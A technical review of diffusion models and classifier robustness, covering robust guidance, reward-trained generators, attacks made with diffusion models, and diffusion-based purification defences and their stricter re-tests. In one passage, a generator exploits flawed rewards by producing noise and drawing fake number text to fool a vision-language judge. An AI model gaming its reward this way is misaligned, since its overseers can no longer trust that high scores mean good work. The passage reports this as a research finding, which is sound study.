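Training a classifier on randomly noised images doesn't necessarily make it resistant to changes chosen to fool it. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) therefore adversarially trained a classifier on noisy ImageNet images and used it to guide a diffusion model. The classifier's gradients were easier for people to interpret than those of an ordinary noise-trained classifier. The generated images improved on several quality measures, and people in a survey preferred them.

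This fits a result that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes for handwritten digits. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier with a large L2 budget, the attack made changes that a person would recognise, such as turning a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop. If raising the classifier's confidence requires such a visible change, the classifier's gradient can usefully steer a generator. Kawar and colleagues' result is also evidence that ordinary guides have an adversarial component, since removing some of it improved the images.

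Wallace's own method, DOODL, adjusts the initial noise and leaves the denoiser's steps unchanged. It runs the whole reverse process, measures a loss on the finished image and uses the gradient to update the noise. Some of the losses used a classifier for bird species or a model that rates how attractive an image is. Wallace reports that DOODL outperformed ordinary classifier guidance in every setting tested.

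However, this search violates the first assumption of the pure-noise argument, since the starting noise is no longer drawn at random. Checking that the noise has a typical length would not fix this, because an optimiser can still choose a very unusual point of that length, where a denoiser that performs well on average may fail.

### Training a generator to score well

A search can also be carried out by changing the generator's weights. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) scored generated images with a reward function and adjusted the diffusion model to make high-scoring images more likely. The method does not need the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels. After training, the model generates images from random noise as usual, without a guide.

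The generator nevertheless learned to exploit some of the rewards. One reward measured how badly an image compresses, and with enough training the generator stopped drawing recognisable subjects and produced fine-grained noise. Another used a vision-language model, which describes images in words, to judge whether a picture matched its prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator sometimes drew the wrong number and added misspelled text resembling the number requested, which the vision-language model counted as evidence of a match.

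The compression result is less surprising than the written numbers, because noise is hard to compress. It shows that the reward was a poor description of a good picture. The written numbers are closer to an adversarial example, since a person counting the animals would not accept them. The images were still generated from pure noise, so starting from noise offers no protection if the weights were optimised against a flawed reward.

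Such training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best distribution is proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where p is the original generator's distribution. If r is the logarithm of a classifier's confidence, this becomes $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, which is the distribution that guidance aims for with γ = 1/β. A weak penalty thus has much the same effect as a high guidance scale. If the reward is 5 points too high on some faulty image, β = 1 makes that image about 150 times as likely relative to others, and β = 0.2 makes it about $7 \times 10^{10}$ times as likely.

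### Can ascent produce pictures, and sampling produce attacks?

Gradient ascent, like sampling, can produce meaningful images, even with a model that nobody had trained to generate them. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) showed this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Ordinary gradient ascent on CLIP's score tends to give noise-like patterns, but the paper's version produced recognisable pictures of what the text described.

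They represented one image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224×224, and optimised all the layers together. If a pixel in a coarse layer covers m pixels of the final image, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those m pixels. When those gradients all point the same way, the sum is m times as large as a single one, but when their signs are random, it is only about √m times as large. For a coarse pixel that covers 28×28 final pixels, these factors are 784 and 28. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes broad, coherent shapes much faster than it changes scattered pixel noise.

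The layers make the images smoother, and Fort and Whitaker found that the results had coarse and fine detail in proportions close to those of natural photographs. The method therefore relies on an assumption about what images look like, though a much simpler one than a diffusion model learns. Its success suggests that CLIP's gradients contain a lot of information about visible objects, mixed with the adversarial patterns that an unrestricted search can produce.

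Diffusion models can also produce attacks. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) alters the estimated image during the reverse process to make a classifier more likely to misclassify it. The denoiser then continues from the altered image, which keeps the result realistic. The method can start from pure noise or a reference photograph, and the paper reports success rates close to 100% against the most robust classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard's robust accuracies, because the generated images don't have to stay within a fixed distance of an original. It shows that a denoiser can produce realistic images that are still adversarial.

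*NatADiff* (2025) builds on the observation that misclassified photographs often contain elements of the wrongly predicted class. It steers the reverse process towards images that combine the true class with the attacker's target class. The resulting attacks fooled other classifiers considerably more often than competing attacks did, as one would expect if they exploit features that many networks share. However, the correct label may be less clear in a mixed image, and an error on an image that people also find ambiguous is weaker evidence of a classifier's failure.

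Both methods use the denoiser to create the attack, so the attack doesn't have to survive denoising. The denoiser makes the images realistic, and the classifier's gradient selects the ones that the classifier mislabels. A defender who trusted images because they came from a diffusion model would have no protection against these attacks.

### How the attack can return with the input

A defence also has to label the particular image that someone submits, and an image generated from pure noise has no connection to that input. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that labelled the generated image instead would be right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. The submitted image therefore has to influence the reverse process, so any adversarial perturbation in it can too.

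One option is to start from pure noise and use the distance to the submitted image x′ as the guide. If the guidance penalises squared distance, the target distribution is proportional to

$$p(x)\, \exp\!\big(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\tau^2\big),$$

where a smaller τ means stronger guidance. This is also the distribution of clean images that could have produced x′ if someone had added Gaussian noise of level τ. So guided generation does the same job as denoising x′ at that noise level, except that it draws one possible clean image instead of averaging them. Starting from pure noise makes no difference to the result if the sampling is exact.

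If the data follow a bell curve with variance v in some direction, then on average a fraction v/(v + τ²) of x′ survives in that direction, whether it comes from the original content or the attack. Guidance weak enough to remove the attack there also removes the original content. The defence is therefore useful only if the two lie mostly in different directions, and with fragile features they do not.

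*MimicDiffusion* (2023) starts from pure noise and guides with the sum of absolute differences, known as the Manhattan distance. This choice has an advantage that one can see from its gradient. For a single colour value, the gradient of $|x_i - x'_i|$ is $\mathrm{sign}(x_i - x'_i)$, which depends only on which of the two is larger. If the attack has added $\delta_i$ to the original value $c_i$, then

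$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x_i - (c_i + \delta_i)\big) = \mathrm{sign}(x_i - c_i) \quad \text{whenever } |x_i - c_i| > |\delta_i|.$$

Under the usual limit of 8/255, the attack therefore does not change this gradient while the generated value is more than 8/255 away from the original. The early guidance can be identical to the guidance the clean image would give, which is the behaviour *MimicDiffusion* aims to imitate.

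Within 8/255, the signs can differ, and the guidance may pull the value towards the attacked version. If the guidance stops before that point, the diffusion model has to fill in the remaining detail from what is typical of photographs. This may be good enough for a large object, but two similar dog breeds might differ in that detail.

*MimicDiffusion* reports an average robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, well above the earlier defences it compares itself with. This figure calls for some caution because the guidance uses the sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates through the guidance therefore gets no useful gradient from the sign function, even though changing x′ by a finite amount can change the finished image. This is a well-known condition for gradient masking, and a convincing test would have to replace the sign function with a smooth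 approximation when it computes the attack.

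## Can denoising an attacked image restore its label?

Denoising can restore the labels of most attacked images if the attacker did not plan for it. Gu and Rigazio (2014) showed this on MNIST in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They altered test digits so that the error rates of four small networks rose from at most 2% to nearly 100%, then tried several ways of cleaning the digits before classifying them again.

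Blurring helped somewhat. For a convolutional network, a wide blur cut the error rate on attacked digits to 43.8%, but raised it on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. A denoising autoencoder, an early form of denoiser, worked much better. Gu and Rigazio trained one on digits with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, without any attacked digits. When it cleaned the inputs first, the four networks mislabelled between 4.9% and 11.5% of the attacked digits. An autoencoder trained on attacks against the same network reduced the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.7%.

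An autoencoder can remove attacks made against the classifier alone, but the two together form one longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked combined networks containing the autoencoders that had trained on attacks, the average change they needed was 0.038 to 0.051 by their measure of distortion, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. They report the same weakness for the denoiser trained on Gaussian noise but don't give sizes.

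They suspected that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because its training ignored the classification task. An error that barely affects the reconstruction can greatly affect the classifier's output, like the small leak between coordinates in the toy denoiser described above. They therefore trained the classifier itself with a penalty on how strongly each layer reacts to changes in its input. This raised the size of the necessary change to between 0.102 and 0.107, but attacks of that size still succeeded every time. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

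### Replacing the image with a generated one

An autoencoder may pass part of an attack on to the classifier. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, tried to prevent this by giving the classifier only images that a generator can produce. They trained a GAN on unaltered images, which gave them a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. To clean an input x′, their defence searches for

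$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x'\|^2$$

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. In most of the experiments, the search took 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. Unlike PixelDefend, which adjusted the pixel values directly, this search adjusts only z.

The idea is that a generator trained on digits can reproduce the strokes of a digit but not the attacker's pattern of tiny pixel changes. The defence fails if the search fits the input too closely. Samangouei and colleagues found that accuracy on attacked digits fell again after a certain number of search steps, because the generated image began to include parts of the attack.

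Defense-GAN appeared to work well. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 14.1%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, a one-step attack reduced the same type of classifier's accuracy to 10.2%, and the defence restored it to 87.9%.

One comparison in the paper casts doubt on these numbers. When Samangouei and colleagues ran the one-step attack on MNIST as a black-box attack, computed on a substitute network, the defended classifier got 91% to 93% of the digits right. In the white-box attack, where the attacker knew the classifier and the defence, it got 98.8% right. More knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, since a white-box attacker can also use the black-box attack. The white-box attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples that existed. The need to trace gradients back through the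 whole search, which Samangouei and colleagues counted as an advantage of the defence, is gradient masking.

### Why a generator also produces images between the classes

In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) described a problem that more training cannot fix. The random numbers z usually come from a single bell curve, so one can move from any z to any other without crossing a gap. A neural network generator G is continuous, meaning that a small change in z makes only a small change in the image. Suppose G(a) is a 3 and G(b) is a 7. As z moves gradually from a to b, the image changes gradually from the 3 to the 7. If the true 3s and the true 7s form separate sets with a gap between them, some of the images along the way must belong to neither set.

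Their theorem states this in terms of density. They draw z from a mixture of $n_Z$ bell curves and assume that the data lie on $n_X$ separate pieces, far enough apart relative to the noise in the data. If $n_Z < n_X$, then for a suitable threshold λ, the region where the generator's density exceeds λ has a different number of connected parts from the region where the true density does. The generator therefore assigns a density of at least λ to some points where the true density is below λ.

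A good generator may rarely produce such in-between images from a random z, since its output can cross the gap within a tiny range of z. But Defense-GAN searches for the z whose output is closest to the attacked image, however improbable that output is, and the closest output may well be an in-between image.

Jang and colleagues tested their argument only on two-dimensional toy data: two half-moons, three spirals and two circles. They moved points 0.2 away from the curve they lay on, then measured how far each projected point was from the original. With too few bell curves, the average error was 0.65 for the half-moons, 1.52 for the spirals and 0.70 for the circles, so on average the projection left points farther from their original positions than the shift had. Some searches ended on a bridge between the classes, and others started near the wrong class and never left it. With one bell curve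 per class, the average errors fell to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18.

The objection depends on the classes being separate, which nobody has established for photographs. A gradual series of real handwritten digits might well connect a 4 to a 9. The objection also applies somewhat differently to denoising. The ideal denoiser in the toy example, tanh(x/σ²), is continuous, so it too returns values between −1 and +1 when x is close to zero. But a reverse process that adds fresh noise at each step returns one of the two data values, +1 with probability (1 + tanh(x/σ²))/2 and −1 otherwise. Near x = 0, the two labels are therefore almost equally likely.

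### Adding noise before removing it

Purification with diffusion models became prominent with DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, so it needs no new training. Time in the diffusion model runs from t = 0 (a clean image) to t = 1 (pure noise), and DiffPure adds noise only up to a small, chosen time t*.

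It begins by adding noise to the submitted image x′:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n, \qquad \alpha = \exp\Big(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\Big),$$

where n is standard Gaussian noise and β(t) sets how fast the noise grows. It then runs the reverse process from t* back to 0 in steps of length h = 0.001. Each step replaces x with

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big(x + 2\,s(x,t)\big)h + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;n',$$

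where s is the learned score and n′ is fresh noise. The x next to the score reverses the shrinking by √α. Finally, the classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about two distributions. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time t, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. The relative entropy between them never increases:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0,$$

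and it stays constant only if the two distributions are already equal. Enough noise will therefore make attacked images as a group nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, and a reverse process that turns noisy clean images into clean images should then do the same for the attacked ones.

The theorem does not guarantee that denoising restores an attacked image's label. It holds for any two distributions, so noise also makes photographs of cats and photographs of dogs more alike. It does not identify an amount of noise that removes an attack but preserves the content. It also does not take labels into account. If an attacker who could alter images without limit replaced every cat with a dog and every dog with a cat, in equal numbers, the clean and attacked distributions would be identical and the relative entropy would be zero, yet every restored label would be wrong.

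A companion theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original x. If the length of the learned score never exceeds $C_s/2$, then with high probability

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where δ is the attack and C is roughly √(2d) for an image with d values. Both terms after ‖δ‖ grow with t*, so the bound is lowest when there is no purification at all. It therefore describes the damage that noise can do and not the repair. Nie and colleagues infer from the two theorems that some intermediate t* works best, and they looked for it by experiment.

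### The original results

On CIFAR-10, with t* = 0.1 and the usual limit of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 89.02%. The best adversarially trained network of the same type, without extra training data, had 65.24% and 87.50%, respectively. With an L2 limit of 0.5 and t* = 0.075, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 78.58%, about the same as the best competitor's 78.32%. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 40.93% with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

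DiffPure's advantage was greatest when the attack differed from the one a competing network was trained on. A network trained against per-pixel changes classified 49.0% of images correctly under such changes, 19.2% under L2 changes of length 1, and 4.8% under an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure, which was not trained on any attack, classified 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% correctly against the same three attacks.

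These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because re-tests, including *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), lowered them. They also come from only 512 test images, since each attack took so much computing. At that sample size, a percentage near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points.

Nie and colleagues also tried an attack computed on the classifier alone, as Gu and Rigazio had first done. The classifier on its own got every attacked image wrong, but with DiffPure in front it got 89.58% right. This is as high as DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so purification undid practically all the damage from an attack that ignored the denoiser. Taking the denoiser into account could have let the attacker lower accuracy by at least 19 more points, to 70.64% or below.

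Randomness in the reverse process greatly affects DiffPure's measured robustness. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that adds the same initial noise but no fresh noise on the way back. This version had slightly higher clean accuracy (90.79%), but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%, about 31 points lower than DiffPure's. They suggest that a fixed path back is easier to attack. In the published version of the paper, they add that introducing more randomness by choosing t* at random did not always improve robustness. Fresh noise may also make the attacker's gradients less reliable, in which case part of the 31-point difference would reflect a weaker attack.

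### How much of the attack does the noise hide?

We can check whether DiffPure adds enough noise to drown out an attack by calculating the noise's standard deviation. In the usual version of this type of diffusion model, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, so at t* = 0.1 the integral of β is about 0.11 and α is about 0.896. Once the noisy image is divided by √α, the added noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − α)/α) ≈ 0.34. The model scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so this is σ ≈ 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For t* = 0.075, the same calculation gives σ ≈ 0.13.

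On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.17 does not hide the largest attack allowed under the per-pixel limit, even though the noise is more than five times as long. Its typical length is 0.17 × √3,072 ≈ 9.4, compared with 1.74 for the attack, but the noise is spread over 3,072 directions. Along the direction of the attack, it has a standard deviation of only 0.17, a tenth of the attack's length.

The total variation distance expresses this as a probability. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. For two inputs a distance D apart, each with Gaussian noise of level σ, it equals

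$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from a guessing game. Someone who knows both inputs receives a noisy copy of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and has to say which it was. The best strategy is to name the closer input. This fails only if the noise along the line between the inputs carries the copy past the midpoint, so the guess is right with probability Φ(D/2σ).

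| Length of the attack (D) | Noise level (σ) | Total variation | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 93% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 97% of the time |
| 1.74 | 0.17 | 0.9999997 | all but about once in 6 million |

The noise therefore makes an attack of length 0.5 slightly harder to recognise, but a full-length attack under the per-pixel limit remains almost perfectly recognisable. Reducing the distance to 0.1 for D = 1.74 would require a σ of about 7, seven times the full range of a pixel value, which would leave hardly anything of the photograph.

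Whatever a defence does after adding the noise, the probability that it outputs a particular label can differ between the clean and the attacked image by at most the total variation distance. A distance of 0.1 would have guaranteed that a label the clean image gets 99% of the time still comes up at least 89% of the time after an attack. At 0.86, the same label could drop to 13%, and for the full-length attack the limit is practically useless.

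However, a large distance does not prove that the defence fails, because the person in the guessing game knows exactly which difference to look for, and a denoiser is not given that information. In the toy example with 1,001 coordinates, the attack has a length of 0.02 × √1,000 ≈ 0.63. With σ = 0.17, the total variation distance is 0.94, so most of the attack's trace survives the noise. The ideal denoiser still removes all of it, because it returns zero in every unused coordinate. Where DiffPure succeeds, it must also do so by ignoring a difference that is still present in the noisy image. Its robustness then depends on which differences the trained denoiser and the classifier ignore, and an attacker can search for ones they do not ignore.

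This also limits what the relative entropy theorem implies. The theorem concerns two large groups of images, which can overlap heavily even though each attacked image remains easy to tell from its own original. It therefore doesn't establish whether denoising can restore the label of an individual image.

### The price of purification

Noise removes fine detail before it removes large shapes, because a large shape covers many pixels and the noise averages out across them. For example, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, using one classifier that detected eyeglasses and another that detected smiles. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. DiffPure ran to t* = 0.5, where σ is about 1.7 under the usual schedule, more than the full range of a pixel value. Averaging over 2,500 pixels reduces this noise to about 0.03, so an object of that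 size can survive.

For eyeglasses, DiffPure's accuracy was 93.77% on clean portraits and 90.63% on attacked ones. For smiles, which depend on smaller details, it was 87.62% and 59.12%. A purifier that compressed and reconstructed each portrait with an autoencoder preserved more of the detail. Its clean accuracy was 99.43% for eyeglasses and 93.55% for smiles, but it got none of the attacked portraits right. The accuracies on attacked portraits are probably too high, because these attacks only approximated the purifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under the same kind of attack, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack.

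Lost detail can turn a correct label into a wrong one even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. Some of this drop comes from drawing a random clean image instead of choosing the most probable class. Suppose a noisy image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Answering "cat" is wrong 10% of the time. A perfect reverse process draws a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10%, whatever the original was, so even a perfect classifier gives the wrong label with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote would bring the error back towards 10%, but it multiplies the computation.

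One could also use more noise and steer the reverse process towards the submitted image to preserve its content. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) lists two methods that do this. However, steering towards an attacked image can also bring back the attack, as the calculation for guided generation showed.

Changes in colour are a separate weakness. Nie and colleagues write that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. The ideal denoiser's formula, v/(v + σ²), suggests a reason. If the average brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs varied by just 0.1, the variance in the direction of a uniform brightness change would be (0.1 × √3,072)² ≈ 31. At σ = 0.17, the denoiser would keep 99.9% of any shift in that direction. The same reasoning applies to a uniform shift in one colour. Many real photographs have a tint,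 so an accurate denoiser would not tend to remove one.

Purification is also slow. With steps of 0.001, DiffPure runs its denoising network about 100 times for a single CIFAR-10 image, 150 times for an ImageNet photograph and up to 500 times for a portrait, whereas the classifier runs once. Nie and colleagues considered this too slow for real-time use. It also slows down an attacker, who has to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps many times. Storing every intermediate result takes so much memory that earlier purification methods had been tested only against black-box attacks or attacks with approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by solving a second equation that recomputes the intermediate images while calculating the gradient, so the gradient's accuracy depends on how closely the recomputed images match the original intermediate images.

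## Does denoising withstand an attacker who knows it is there?

Later tests measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at below 20% by the strictest count, down from the 70.64% originally reported. The testers kept the defence and the attacker's budget the same, but they used better gradients and ran the purifier more than once on each attacked image.

### What a fair attack has to include

A fair test attacks the denoiser and the classifier together. Write $f_\xi(x)$ for the purified image, where ξ stands for all the random numbers drawn during purification, and L for the loss of the classifier that follows. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over ξ. By the chain rule, its gradient is

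$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[J_\xi(x)^{\top}\,\nabla L\big(f_\xi(x),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where the matrix $J_\xi$ contains the slopes of the purified image with respect to the input. With K denoising steps, $J_\xi$ is a product of K such matrices, one per step. An attack becomes weaker than it could be if it gets these slopes wrong or averages over too few values of ξ.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients it follows are wrong. Among the defences tested, which compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, a learned compressor called Hyperprior seemed immune to PGD on ImageNet. Accuracy was 78.7% without an attack and 78.8% under an attack with a budget of 4/255. Yet an attack computed on the classifier alone cut accuracy to 48.8%. As with Defense-GAN, the attack that took the defence into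 account did worse, so the gradients through the compressor had to be faulty. When the researchers replaced these gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as well as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018 that the attacker run the real defence forwards but use the slopes of a simpler, similar function to compute the gradient. Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's slopes, and accuracy fell to 0.98%.

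The simplest substitute is to pretend that the purifier returns its input unchanged, so that $J_\xi$ is the identity matrix. This works tolerably for blurring or compression, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that it works badly for diffusion models, because these make large, structured changes even to clean images. A test that relies on this substitute can therefore make a weak defence look strong.

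Randomness needs a different remedy because a gradient computed for one draw of ξ is partly specific to that draw, and the next purification will use another. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over n draws divides the random error by √n, which is about 3 for ten draws and about 11 for 128.

An attacker can save memory over the long chain of denoising steps by storing only the intermediate images and repeating each step's calculation when computing the gradient. In principle this gives the exact gradient, but it is easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in every earlier implementation it examined. In one case, rounding made the backward calculation run the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times from the forward calculation.

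They also found a missing gradient in the tests of MimicDiffusion, the defence described above that starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide. An attacker can influence the output only through this guidance, and standard software does not differentiate through it unless configured to. With that gradient restored, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even though the defence now took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

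### DiffPure through successive tests

Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-tested DiffPure in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They recommended plain PGD with exact gradients averaged over the noise and estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84%. Liu and Wei report that figure in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), along with a similar estimate of 45.83% by Li and colleagues, but give no sample size for either.

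A third group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), varied the strength of the attack on the same 1,024 images in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04%, close to the original figure, under 20 steps of PGD with a single draw of noise per step. Averaging over ten draws lowered it to 55.96%, and 200 steps with 20 draws lowered it to 48.93%. Most of the original advantage therefore disappeared once the attack accounted for the randomness.

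| Test | Attack and way of counting | Budget | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients, one purification | 8/255 | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, exact gradients, averaged over noise | 8/255 | – | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 1 draw | 8/255 | 1,024 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 8/255 | 1,024 | 55.96% |
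| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 8/255 | 1,024 | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps, corrected gradients, one purification | 8/255 | 256 | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 20 steps, corrected gradients, all of 20 purifications must be right | 8/255 | 256 | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, all of 10 purifications must be right | 8/255 | 256 | 17.19% |
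| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, majority vote of 10 | 8/255 | 256 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 | Perceptual limit | 256 | 2.73% to 3.13% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different classifiers and samples. With 256 images, a result near 40% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

One comparison in *DiffBreak* also needs correcting. Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% with 62.11%, which they attribute to the earlier test by Liu and colleagues. That figure is for a version of DiffPure with a specially trained denoiser, and plain DiffPure had 55.96%. So the corrected gradients, with only ten attack steps, lowered the figure by about 8 points rather than 14.

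### Should one wrong answer count?

DiffPure's output is random, so purifying an attacked image once is a poor way to measure how often the defence gets that image wrong. If the classifier mislabels each purified copy with probability 0.1, the image will usually be counted as robust after a single trial. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will see at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

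The 17.19% figure comes from a strict count. Kassis and colleagues purified ten copies after each step of the attack and recorded a success as soon as one copy was mislabelled, so an image could have to be labelled correctly after as many as 1,000 purifications. This count suits a spam filter or a login check, where an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, but it is too harsh for a system that classifies each image once and acts on that answer.

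They propose taking a majority vote over several purified copies instead. If each of ten copies is wrong with probability 0.1, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is below 0.2%. But a vote helps only if the classifier labels most copies correctly, so an attacker who pushes the error rate above one half can make voting worse than a single purification. If each copy is wrong with probability 0.6 and the wrong answers agree, a single purification is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 128 copies is right only about 1% of the time.

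With a vote over ten copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.45%. The attack was much weaker when its gradients were computed as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, and DiffPure then kept 72.27%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and votes over eight copies, robust accuracy was between about 30% and 33% for the two classifiers tested.

### Does the attack change what the denoiser does?

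The usual argument for purification assumes an ideal denoiser. Its reverse process favours outputs that are both probable as photographs and close to the submitted image, as in the formula for guided generation above. It should therefore almost never produce an output that looks nothing like a photograph, whatever the attacker submits.

Kassis and colleagues object that this describes the true score, whereas a real purifier uses a trained network that an attacker can mislead. Their main theorem is that an attack on the whole pipeline optimises the denoiser's behaviour along the entire reverse process, so that the denoiser produces images the classifier mislabels. They write the denoiser's parameters as if they depended on the input, although the network's weights stay fixed. The input changes the sequence of noisy images that the network receives, and an attacker can use the gradient to choose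 an input that leads to useful mistakes at every step.

Put this way, the theorem is close to a restatement of the chain rule. It explains why exact gradients matter, and it undermines the idea that an attacker can only look for perturbations that survive a fixed filter. It does not show how often the attack will succeed, or that the denoiser causes every success. Even an ideal denoiser would preserve a fragile feature that occurs in real photographs, and the classifier could then misclassify the image without any error by the denoiser.

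The experiments give the claim some support. Two earlier attacks, DiffAttack and DiffHammer, added components designed to get around the purifier, but these made little difference against DiffPure once all the attacks used corrected gradients. Under the majority vote, robust accuracy was 39.45% for both the standard attack and DiffAttack and 38.28% for DiffHammer, a difference of three images.

### Changes that are too broad for noise to hide

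The vote still left DiffPure with some robustness, and Kassis and colleagues suspected that this depended on the kind of change the attack made. PGD treats each pixel separately and tends to produce fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, which noise covers easily. A change spread smoothly over many pixels should survive much better. The calculation above supports this, since the ideal denoiser kept 99.9% of a uniform shift in brightness.

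The attack adapts a method for removing watermarks. It passes the image through a series of smoothing filters, with a different filter at each pixel, and also changes the pixels directly. It adjusts the filters and the direct changes together until the classifier errs. The per-pixel limit is replaced by a requirement that the attack stay below 0.05 on LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two images by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them.

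On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another, even though it voted over 128 copies. On ImageNet, it was 0% with all three classifiers tested. Using an adversarially trained classifier didn't help either, with accuracy at 0.78%.

These results are not directly comparable with those for a limit of 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixel values by more. A defender could also argue that LPIPS relies on a neural network, so a low score does not guarantee that people will see no difference. Kassis and colleagues based their threshold on earlier work that had found such changes hard to see. Still, any claim that a denoiser protects against changes people don't notice has to be tested against this kind of attack.

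### How much of the protection comes from randomness?

Liu and colleagues tested the role of randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. They compared a purifier that adds noise at the start and fresh noise during denoising, as DiffPure does, with one that adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically.

When the attacker knew the initial noise, the purifier with the fixed path lost almost all its robustness, while the other kept a large part until the attacker also knew the noise from the reverse process. If the initial noise protected by washing out the attack, revealing it should have affected both purifiers in much the same way. The researchers concluded that purification works mainly by steering attackers away from the most effective direction, and that its ability to remove an attack can be weak.

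Liu and Wei ran a similar test with the random seed fixed during both the attack and the evaluation. On CIFAR-10, a DiffPure-style purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD when the attacker didn't know the noise, 59.3% when PGD averaged over noise draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet, with a cruder gradient, knowledge of the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Two attacks on the same image with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08, and an attack averaged over draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for a particular seed. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a correlation of about 0.02, so the averaged attack resembles the best one more than chance would explain, but it is a compromise between many different targets.

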